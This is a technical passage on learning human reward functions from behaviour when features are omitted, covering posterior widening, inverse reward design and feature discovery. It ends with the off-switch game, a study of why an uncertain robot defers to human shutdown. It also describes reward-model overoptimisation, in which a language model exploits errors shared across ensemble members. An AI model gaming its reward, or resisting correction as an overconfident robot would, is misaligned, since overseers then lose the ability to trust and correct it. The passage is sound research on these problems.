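A stable bias is much harder to rule out. Suppose another driver cares only about speed but wrongly believes that the school road is congested. This driver could choose the four roads in the same proportions as the driver who wants to avoid the school. A helpful machine should take the mistaken driver along the school road, which is faster than that driver thinks, and keep the other driver away from it.

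### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a general version of this problem exists. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. One possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so every reward function fits when paired with it. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because nothing yet limits how the planner behaves there. Whichever policy a machine then adopts, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

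The usual remedy in such cases is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and give three absurd pairs that are among the simplest:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
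- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only a few lines of code beyond π. A pair that most people would find reasonable probably needs many more, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable pair has to include the size of each effect. The claim that reasonable pairs need more code is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments.

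They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour at almost the same complexity. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell a driver who wants to avoid the school and plans sensibly from one who wants to pass it but reliably does the opposite.

One objection is that the argument seems to apply equally to physics, where one could divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in similarly absurd ways. Physicists nevertheless find sensible laws. Perhaps the shortest program that predicts a person's behaviour computes something like goals and plans in order to do so, and an observer could find them by inspecting the program. But the observer would need a criterion for recognising a goal, and behaviour does not provide one. Steven Byrnes raised a similar question in an online exchange with Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect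 model of the brain would help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against assuming too much, citing Milli and colleagues' 2017 work on obedient robots, in which a wrong reward model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

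### How much a learner has to assume

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether modest assumptions are enough. They used a neural network as the planner and assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also gave the learner the person's reward function for some tasks and trained the planner on those. In another, they gave it no rewards but started from a planner trained to be optimal, then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together.

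The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents in 14-by-14 gridworlds. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how often their moves would go astray. Half of the 12 also chose noisily. Shah and colleagues planned optimally for each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan collected.

| How the learner obtained its planner | Share of maximum reward |
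|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is the result we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A network that can learn any planner can explain the behaviour with almost any reward function, and the one it learns is nearly useless. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that people are close to optimal.

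Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains from learning biases, because a neural network plans only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards reached 86.9%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases, although the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators because it failed badly with some of the noisy ones.

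The learner in these experiments could assign any reward to any square, so no feature was missing. An omitted feature could undermine the version with known rewards. Suppose the designer believes that the driver wants only speed on the training trips, but the driver also avoids one road for a reason the designer left out. The network will then learn to treat this avoidance as a bias, and the machine will discount it on every later trip.

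### Comparing two posteriors

A newer test by Liu and colleagues looks for misfit without requiring anyone to choose a summary of the data. It compares the forecasts of two posteriors. The ordinary one minimises the average negative log likelihood plus the relative entropy to the prior. The other, which they call predictively oriented, takes the average before the logarithm:

−Σᵢ log Σ p(θ) P_θ(xᵢ) + D(p‖q),

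where the outer sum runs over the observations xᵢ and the inner one over the weights. Like QVIRL's objective, this favours a mixture of weights that predicts well as a whole. If the model is right, the two forecasts should converge as data accumulate. If it is wrong, the ordinary posterior still narrows to one best θ, while the predictively oriented one can stay spread out.

When the earlier learner with only three possible weights observes a driver who goes fast on 60% of trips, the ordinary posterior ends up forecasting 50% and the predictively oriented posterior about 60%. Comparing these forecasts is better than comparing the posteriors, because the predictively oriented posterior can stay wide even when one of the three weights describes the driver exactly.

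Liu and colleagues test whether a difference is large enough to matter by simulating many data sets from the fitted model and recomputing both posteriors for each. They flag a problem if the real difference is larger than nearly all the simulated ones. In three small regression problems, the real difference was far outside the simulated range when the model was wrong. Detection was easier with larger samples and harder with more parameters.

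Liu and colleagues also tried the comparison on a simulated seismology problem, inferring wave speeds in 441 grid cells from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. With the right sensor positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. With the wrong ones, they clearly differed, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. Repeated simulation would have taken too much computation, so they compared the posteriors by eye. They have not tested the method on reward functions, where each simulated data set would require many rounds of planning.

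The driver examples suggest when the test would work. Suppose a driver choosing among three roads of different speeds avoids the middle-speed road because of a dangerous bend, which has a weight of −2 but is omitted from the model. The ordinary posterior concentrates at a speed weight of zero and forecasts the middle road on a third of trips. An equal mixture of the weights +2.7 and −2.7 forecasts the correct 6.3%, so the two posteriors disagree. On the four-route menu, every speed weight gives the two fast roads equal probability, and so does every mixture of speed weights, so the test cannot detect the missing school feature.

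The following table shows which alarms the different drivers would eventually set off.

| Driver | Low β | Check on individual roads | Two posteriors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, avoids the school | no | no | no |
| Four routes, avoids the school | no | yes | no |
| Three speeds, avoids the middle road | yes | yes | yes |
| Three speeds, seeks out the middle road | yes | yes | no |
| Three speeds, chooses at random | yes | no | no |

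The random driver has no missing feature, so the low β in the last row is a false alarm. The check on individual roads does best, but these menus have at most four roads. In a road network as large as Pittsburgh's, most complete routes would appear in the records only once or not at all. Someone would have to group them before checking, and the grouping would determine which omissions the check could find.

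### Information that only the demonstrator had

Sometimes the missing feature is a fact about the situation that changes between decisions. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, an ordinary learner infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. An equally good explanation is that all the decisions were right and the doctors saw something the records omit.

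Benac and colleagues measure how much information would have to be missing for the second explanation to hold. Their method first fits an ordinary reward function to the recorded observations and freezes it. It then adjusts the reward separately for each trajectory in particular regions of the state space, penalizing the total size of the adjustments. Their average size measures the missing information. An adjustment counts only once even if it affects several decisions in the same trajectory, which seems right for a fact such as a patient's medical history.

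They tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. In each setting they varied how much the learner could observe. Accuracy is the percentage of the demonstrator's actions that the fitted model matched. For navigation, it includes only actions in places where hidden information affected the decision.

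| Setting | Accuracy without adjustments | Accuracy with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
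| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustments is more informative than the gains in accuracy, which are expected because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to that trajectory's own actions. In navigation, the size tracked the number of hidden facts rather than the number of decisions. In intensive care, adding features that predict little barely changed the size, while adding all the recorded features more than halved it. The adjustments also clustered around the places and times at which the ordinary model failed, which showed where information was missing.

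The method would suit the driver who sometimes has a child in the car. If each week is one trajectory, the weeks with the child need adjustments that the other weeks do not. The method is less suited to a constant dislike of one road. Its ordinary reward function is a neural network that takes the recorded observations and actions as inputs. If the records identify the road, the network can learn the dislike directly, and no information appears to be missing.

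Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted almost optimally, so their method treats any inconsistency between clinicians as missing information. Even with all the recorded features, the intensive-care data needed an average adjustment of 5.63. This may partly reflect bedside observations missing from the database, and partly clinicians treating similar patients differently for no good reason. Benac and colleagues accept that choosing between such explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the records more.

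## Widening the posterior and adding features

A designer who suspects that a feature is missing can only widen the posterior, use knowledge of how someone wrote the objective, or add the missing feature. The right choice depends on the fault. A wider interval may be enough if a driver's trips are less independent than the learner assumes, but if the driver avoids a school, the learner needs some way to represent schools.

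### Tempering

The simplest repair raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) × q(X | θ)^α.

Statisticians call the result a tempered or power posterior, and α the learning rate. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary posterior and setting it to 0 gives the prior. With α = 0.5, a hundred trips count as fifty. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, proved that with many observations this posterior is approximately normal, with

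centre: the maximum-likelihood estimate, covariance: V⁻¹/(αn).

The power α appears only in the covariance, so tempering does not move the centre. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023) proved the corresponding result for the posterior mean in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*.

On the two-route menu, where the fast road passes the school, the ordinary 95% interval for the speed weight after 100 trips is −1 ± 0.44, but the driver's actual weight is +1. Setting α to 0.5 widens the interval to ±0.63. The interval reaches +1 only when α falls to about 0.05, which gives 100 trips the weight of five. After 1,000 trips, α would have to be 0.005.

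Avella Medina and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a missing variable in a regression. An outcome depends on W with weight θ₀ and on Z with weight γ₀, but the statistician records only W. The estimate settles at

θ₀ + E[WWᵀ]⁻¹ E[WZᵀ] γ₀,

the true weight plus the part of Z's effect that W picks up through its correlation with Z. They also derive the best α for someone who thinks the model might be wrong, where "best" means closest on average, in relative entropy, to the posterior that the right model would have given. For a single weight, their formula simplifies to

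tempered variance = ordinary variance + (probability that the model is wrong) × (bias)².

Suppose the slow road past the school closes on the four-route menu. After 1,000 trips, the learner's speed weight is centred on 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.074, although the true weight is 1. A designer who gives a 10% probability to a missing feature would widen the standard deviation to 0.19. The 95% interval then runs from 0.05 to 0.81 and still misses the true weight. The interval reaches 1 only if the designer raises the probability of a missing feature to at least 24%. These figures are rough, because the derivation assumes that this probability shrinks as observations accumulate. The formula also requires the size of the bias, and a designer who knew that could correct the estimate directly. Avella Medina and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate the true weight consistently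 from a wrong model, and they leave the practical choice of α to later work.

### Sandwich corrections and bagging

Most statistical work on this problem has the more modest aim of constructing an interval that covers the best-fitting weights θ* at its nominal rate. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026), for example, defines the target as the parameter that minimises the average loss. The interval must then use the sandwich covariance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which measures how much the estimate varies from one set of demonstrations to another.

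With one weight, α = V/J gives the posterior the right width. This α is 0.71 for the driver who avoids the middle of three speeds, which widens the posterior, and 3.13 for the driver who seeks out the middle speed, which narrows it. With several weights, a single α is usually not enough, because it can match the whole covariance only if J is proportional to V (*Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, 2025). In simulations with a network model, *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) found that raising the learning rate generally harmed coverage more for an interaction parameter than for the others. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) proposes a formula that can be set to err towards smaller values of α, which give wider intervals.

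Another method corrects all the weights together by stretching each draw from the posterior:

θ′ = θ̂ + A(θ − θ̂), with A chosen so that A V⁻¹ Aᵀ = V⁻¹JV⁻¹.

Here θ̂ is the centre of the posterior, and a draw that lies exactly there does not move.

Bagging reaches a similar width by resampling. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw m observations at random from the n recorded ones, allowing repeats, and compute the ordinary posterior for that sample. They do this 50 to 100 times and average the posteriors. The centre of the average is the mean of the separate centres, which stays close to θ̂. The covariance is approximately

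(V⁻¹ + V⁻¹JV⁻¹)/m.

The first term is the model's posterior width, and the second is the variation between the resampled data sets. With m = n, the variance is about twice the correct value if the model is right, and is never too small if the model is wrong. For a single weight, m = (1 + V/J)n gives the right width.

In reward learning, each of those posteriors needs its own round of planning, although the rounds can run in parallel. In *Variational bagging*, Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by replacing each posterior with a variational approximation. They show that bagging can recover correlations between parameters that the simplest approximations leave out.

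The table compares the standard deviations of the speed weight after 1,000 trips.

| Driver | True weight | Centre, all methods | Ordinary | Tempered, α = 0.5 | Sandwich | Bagged, m = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, avoids the school | 1 | −1 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| Four routes less the slow one past the school | 1 | 0.43 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.074 | 0.104 |
| Four routes, avoids the school | 1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
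| Three speeds, avoids the middle road | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.060 |
| Three speeds, seeks out the middle road | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

In the first two rows, the true weight is more than five standard deviations from the centre under every method. In the third row, the weight is right, but every method assigns probability 1 to the two fast roads being equally good. Even the prior, at α = 0, has no spread in the difference in their reward.

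Huggins and Miller also use bagging as a diagnostic. If the model's posterior has the right width, the best m is about 2n, so a different value indicates a mismatch. The diagnostic would flag both of the three-speed drivers, whose best m would be 1.7n and 4.1n. For the drivers in the first three rows, the best m would be 2n, as if nothing were missing.

Widening the posterior works best for the driver who has a child in the car in some weeks, which makes trips within the same week similar. Tempering with α = 0.37 restores the coverage of the 95% interval. Bagging also helps if the program resamples whole weeks, because resampling single trips would ignore the similarity within weeks. The corrected interval surrounds a weight of 0.85, which is a fair summary of the driver's trips overall but does not describe the weeks with the child, when the apparent weight is 0, or the other weeks, when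 it is 2.2.

A generalised Bayesian posterior goes further and replaces the log likelihood with another loss ℓ:

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) exp(−w ℓ(X, θ)),

where w sets the scale. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that this can move the centre, since different losses settle on different parameters when the model is wrong. The log loss becomes infinite as the probability of an observed event approaches zero, so a few outliers can dominate the estimate, and robust losses limit their influence. That would help with corrupted records. But a driver who avoids the school on most trips is not producing outliers, and on the two-route menu a weight of −1 predicts the driver's behaviour exactly. Every loss that is lowest for the true distribution therefore settles on −1 as well.

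### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models rarely list features at all. They train a neural network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually assume that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the network's score. This is the maximum-entropy path formula with only two paths to choose from. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. Sampling a posterior over all the parameters of a large network takes too much computation, so developers may train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. They can then train the language model to raise the lowest score that any member gives, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

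Disagreement between ensemble members reveals only the errors they don't share. A member's error on an answer can be written as b + eⱼ, where b is the same for every member and eⱼ is specific to member j. If b is 1 and the eⱼ have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of five members is typically off by 1.02, although their spread suggests that any one of them is off by only about half that. Using the lowest score among the members has the same weakness. If five members each had an independent 50% chance of overlooking a flaw, all five would overlook it only 3% of the time. But if they overlook it because no rater ever penalised it, adding members does not help.

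An ensemble of the speed-only learners is the extreme case. Its members, trained on different samples of trips from the four-route menu, have different speed weights, but each gives the two fast roads equal scores.

The first large experiments, in 2023, were encouraging. Thomas Coste and colleagues studied overoptimisation, in which a language model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. To measure the "true" reward, they replaced human raters with a bigger reward model. Cautious use of an ensemble practically eliminated overoptimisation when they selected the best of many sampled answers. With reinforcement learning it reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model prevented it. The raters could not have a blind spot in this set-up, because the bigger model defined what counted as good.

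In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different rewards once a language model was trained against them. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Neither kind stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all the members shared.

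Shared data can produce such errors in robotics too. Merker and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy for the finding that reward models calibrated only on acceptable robot behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Training more ensemble members on the same examples would presumably repeat the mistake. Calibration scores like those in *RewardUQ* might not reveal it, because they compare predicted preferences with the choices raters made.

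### A stated objective as evidence

Inverse reward design uses knowledge of how the fault arises. A designer writes a reward function with certain environments in mind and checks that the robot behaves well in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward function, with weights w̃, as evidence about the true weights θ. They assume that the designer is more likely to write w̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

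P(w̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the list of feature expectations of a robot that follows w̃ in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | w̃) ∝ q(θ) exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z̃(θ),

where Z̃(θ) adds up exp(β θ·φ) over every reward function the designer could have written. Each term in that sum requires a solution to a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a sample or replace it with Z(θ)^β, the normaliser of the path formula raised to the power β. With the second approximation, the robot reasons as if it had watched β demonstrations with average features φ̃. A stated objective then leaves the same gaps as demonstrations do, and the weight on anything absent from training keeps its prior.

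Their test environment is a grid of terrain squares. In training, 70% of the squares are dirt and 30% are grass. In the test map, 66.5% are dirt, 28.5% are grass and 5% are lava. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer would also want it to avoid lava, but never considers lava when writing the reward function. A robot that follows the function as written may drive across the lava.

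The cautious robot samples weights from its posterior, finds each path's lowest reward under those weights, and chooses the path for which this is highest. Suppose the direct path crosses one square of lava and is worth 2 before counting the lava, while the detour is worth 1.5. Suppose also that the five sampled lava weights are −1.4, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.4. The direct path is worth 2 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. In the worst case the direct path is worth 0.6, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

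This robot's caution depends partly on the number of samples. With a standard normal prior on the lava weight, the lowest of five draws averages −1.2, the lowest of 50 averages −2.2 and the lowest of 1,000 averages −3.2. Drawing more samples would therefore make the robot accept longer detours, even though its beliefs had not changed.

The robot can also look for the worst case separately for each square instead of once for the whole path. Suppose lava and ice are both unfamiliar terrains, and one sample has weights of −1.4 for lava and 0.9 for ice, while another has 0.6 and −1.2. A path that crosses one square of each has a worst-case penalty of 0.6 if the same sample must apply to the whole path, and 2.6 if the robot takes the lowest weight for each square. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-square version much more reliable. They suggest that a small set of samples rarely includes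 one with pessimistic weights for every terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose path A is worth 5 under one candidate reward function and 1 under another, while path B is worth 4 and 2. Their worst cases are 1 and 2, so the robot takes B. If the designer measures every reward relative to path A, then A is worth 0 under both candidates and B is worth −1 and 1, so the robot takes A. Among the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, the average features from training worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar.

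A second experiment used two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Training fixes only the sum of the two weights on "target", as it did for speed and the school on the two-route menu. If that sum is 1 and the weights have independent standard normal priors, a square that both sensors identify as the target is worth 1 with no uncertainty. The weight on one sensor's "target" reading has a 95% interval from −0.89 to 1.89. The cautious robot goes to the square that both sensors identify as the target.

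These results depend on what the robot's inputs contain. In the harder experiments, the robot had no indicator for lava. Each terrain produced its own distribution over 50 raw measurements, and the designer fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. Caution still worked, because reward functions that penalised lava's unusual measurements fitted the training behaviour as well as the designer's function did. It worked much less well when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The planner then received some lava squares labelled as targets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the robot received only each square's colour values, a linear reward function probably could not represent what the designer wanted.

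The method also depends on the omitted thing being absent from training. Suppose the feature list includes the school indicator g, and the designer tests a machine rewarded only for speed in a town without schools. The school weight keeps its interval of ±1.96, so a cautious machine would be careful around the first school it encountered. If the designer instead tests it on the four-route menu and fails to notice that it passes a school on half its trips, then with β = 100 the machine infers a school weight of 0 ± 0.4, because the method assumes that a designer who minded would have chosen a different reward function. The true weight of −2 is ten standard deviations from that estimate.

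A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the method with batches of such questions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treat them all as observations of one true reward function. The reward function for an environment with schools can then supply a weight for schools, which the other environments leave undetermined.

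### When sources conflict

Evidence about a person's values often comes from more than one source. A driver's trips on the two-route menu suggest a speed weight of −1, but the driver says that fast roads are better, which another program translates into +1. Suppose each source yields a normal distribution around its estimate with a standard deviation of 0.23. Multiplying the two distributions, which Bayes' rule justifies when the evidence is independent and the models are correct, gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The learner is now more certain than it would be from either source alone, and it concludes that the driver doesn't care about speed, which neither source suggested.

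Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that a conflict like this means at least one of the models is wrong, and that the learner should switch to a broader distribution. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts from two reward functions and generates each sample as follows.

1. Draw a proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each of which follows the first reward function with probability b and the second otherwise.
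3. Fit a maximum-causal-entropy reward function to the whole set and keep its weights.

For the driver, one weight predicts fast trips 26.9% of the time and the other 73.1%. If b is 0.25, about 61.6% of the simulated trips are fast, and the fitted weight is 0.47. With a large set of trips in each round and the distribution of b from Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, about 64% of the samples would lie below −0.5 or above 0.5, so the learner retains both explanations.

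They proved that every sampled reward function leads to feature expectations that are a mixture of those from the two sources. Acting on any of these reward functions is therefore never worse for the person than acting on the worse source. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in the listed features. If the person also cares about something those features leave out, a policy can match the mixture and still do worse than both sources.

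A broader distribution helps an assistant decide when to ask. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought the cheapest. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. If the assistant added together the reward functions inferred from her statement and her past purchases, it would book the $2 flight without asking her. The researchers want it to consider all four flights possible and check with Alice.

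How broad the distribution should be is a matter of judgment, as their simulated kitchen shows. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, and it can't undo any step. One source assigns a reward of 3 to cake and 0 to toast, the other does the reverse, and both assign 1 to pasta. With the basic method, the robot makes dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. A variant allows for errors in each weight separately, so it includes the possibility that cake and toast are both worth nothing and the person wants pasta. With that variant, the robot leaves the flour unused. Either choice could be right, depending on how the sources went wrong.

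### Longer lists and learned features

A designer can add many features in the hope that the important one is among them. On the four-route menu, this would work well if the added features included the school. After 100 trips, the learner would estimate the school weight at about −2 ± 0.6.

However, surplus features add noise. Suppose the list also contains 20 features that the driver does not care about, each present on half of the available routes and unrelated to the others. After 100 trips, each of their estimated weights is off by about 0.2. On a route with ten of these features, the errors combine to about 0.63, more than half the effect of speed. A prior that keeps suspect weights close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, reduces the combined error to about 0.13. But if the designer mistakenly applies the same prior to the school weight, the learner estimates it at −0.3, with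 an interval of only −0.48 to −0.13.

People can also teach a feature directly. In 2021, Andreea Bobu and three colleagues had people guide a robot arm from positions where the missing feature was strong to positions where it was weak, for example from just above a laptop to the far side of the table. The feature should fall steadily along the way, so any two positions on the path form a comparison. A neural network φ learns from these comparisons through the same choice model that reward models use:

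P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

The robot then adds φ to its list of features and infers φ's weight in the usual way. The resulting reward functions generalised better than those of a deep network that learned from ordinary demonstrations. The person has to know which feature is missing, though, and be able to vary it more or less independently of the others. The robot's raw inputs also have to contain the information needed to compute it. A driver could teach "close to the school" by driving away from its gate, but if the robot records only map coordinates, it learns to avoid that location rather than schools in general.

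Language models can propose features that a person would otherwise have to teach. In 2024, Andi Peng and colleagues alternated between asking a language model which features might explain the demonstrations and fitting weights to its suggestions, continuing while something remained unexplained. On the four-route menu, the uneven use of the two fast roads would prompt a search, and a language model might well guess "passes a school". On the two-route menu, nothing is left to explain, so the search would never start.

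A language model can also shorten a list of candidate features. Merker and colleagues gave their simulated robot eight features, of which four mattered to the task and four were distances to irrelevant objects such as an apple and a fork. They asked a language model about each feature in turn, telling it to keep the feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it if in doubt. This works for irrelevant objects such as the apple, but it would also tend to remove features that only an unusual person cares about. The robot would then neither learn weights for those features nor ask about them.

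### Asking about neglected features

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the school is on the list, a driver on the four-route menu who passes it on 12% of trips produces a variance of 0.105, compared with 0.25 for a driver who pays no attention to it. To decide what counts as high, they first simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and record the variance of each feature when people attend to it and when they do not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every possible set of neglected features:

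P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × Π P(variance of feature i | neglected or not).

When the robot fits the weights, it gives the features in the most probable set a low rationality coefficient in the original demonstrations and a high one in the demonstrations it requested. It does the reverse for the other features.

In May 2026, Merker and colleagues tested the request itself with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. They told every participant the same four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, stay away from the laptop, and stay away from people. Each participant then gave demonstrations under three conditions.

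| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The changes are small because they are expressed as fractions of the gap between the best and worst available trajectories, but the explanation condition differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.001). People who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

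Most of the gain came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. When it gave all demonstrations the same coefficients, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as without guidance. When it applied the special coefficients in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore help mainly by justifying the special coefficients, because it gives some reason to assume that people attended to the feature the robot had just named. Workload was similar in all three conditions. Five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

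In the October 2026 sequel, where people choose between trajectories, Merker and colleagues first summarise the posterior from the demonstrations as a normal distribution. They then flatten it for neglected features, keep the estimates for well-demonstrated ones, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. The robot asks the question expected to be most informative under this edited distribution, so most of its questions concern the neglected features.

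In simulation, the advantage over a standard method that kept the unedited posterior was 11.3% after ten questions, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Shrinking only the irrelevant weights helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. When the program wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and needed several answers to recover.

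Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the edited distribution and with and without an explanation of what to attend to. Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, and participants reported a lower workload with them.

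Directing attention so narrowly has a drawback. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. The simulated person answered as if only that feature mattered, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly reported being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over everything else.

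In both user studies, the robot did not have to discover which feature the demonstrations had neglected. The explanations in the first study always named the right feature, and the second study supplied the correct division of features into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant. The simulations did test the diagnosis, but only among features on a candidate list. Neither method can flag a feature missing from that list, because it has no values for that feature from which to compute a variance, and no way to ensure that two trajectories it generates will differ in that feature.

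## Whether an uncertain machine still defers to people

A person who can stop the machine may catch an omission that neither the posterior nor a question about a listed feature reveals. The driver can see that the car is heading for the school and say no without knowing what the learner left out. This works only if the machine lets people stop it, and the best-known argument that it would let them relies on its uncertainty about the reward.

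### The off-switch argument

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting a person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the action's value to the person, where switching the robot off has a value of zero.

The argument assumes that a robot aims only to maximise a person's reward but does not know what that reward is. It also assumes that the person knows whether U, the reward from the robot's proposed action, is positive, and allows the action only if it is. Waiting for the person's decision therefore yields U when the action is good and zero when it is bad, which is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both cases. Uncertainty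 about the reward thus gives the robot a reason to defer, and that reason weakens as the uncertainty shrinks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable to its users when the variance of its belief equalled that of the correct posterior. The argument for deference therefore depends on calibrated uncertainty, and a designer can't safely get the same result by making the robot as unsure as possible.

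The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. If the person never makes a mistake and the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes

Δ = σ × d(z) − |μ| × Φ(−z), with z = |μ|/σ.

Here d(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under the curve to the left of −z. The gain is largest when the mean μ is zero, so that the robot cannot tell whether the action is good, and it falls very quickly once μ is several standard deviations from zero.

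### What a veto is worth to the learner

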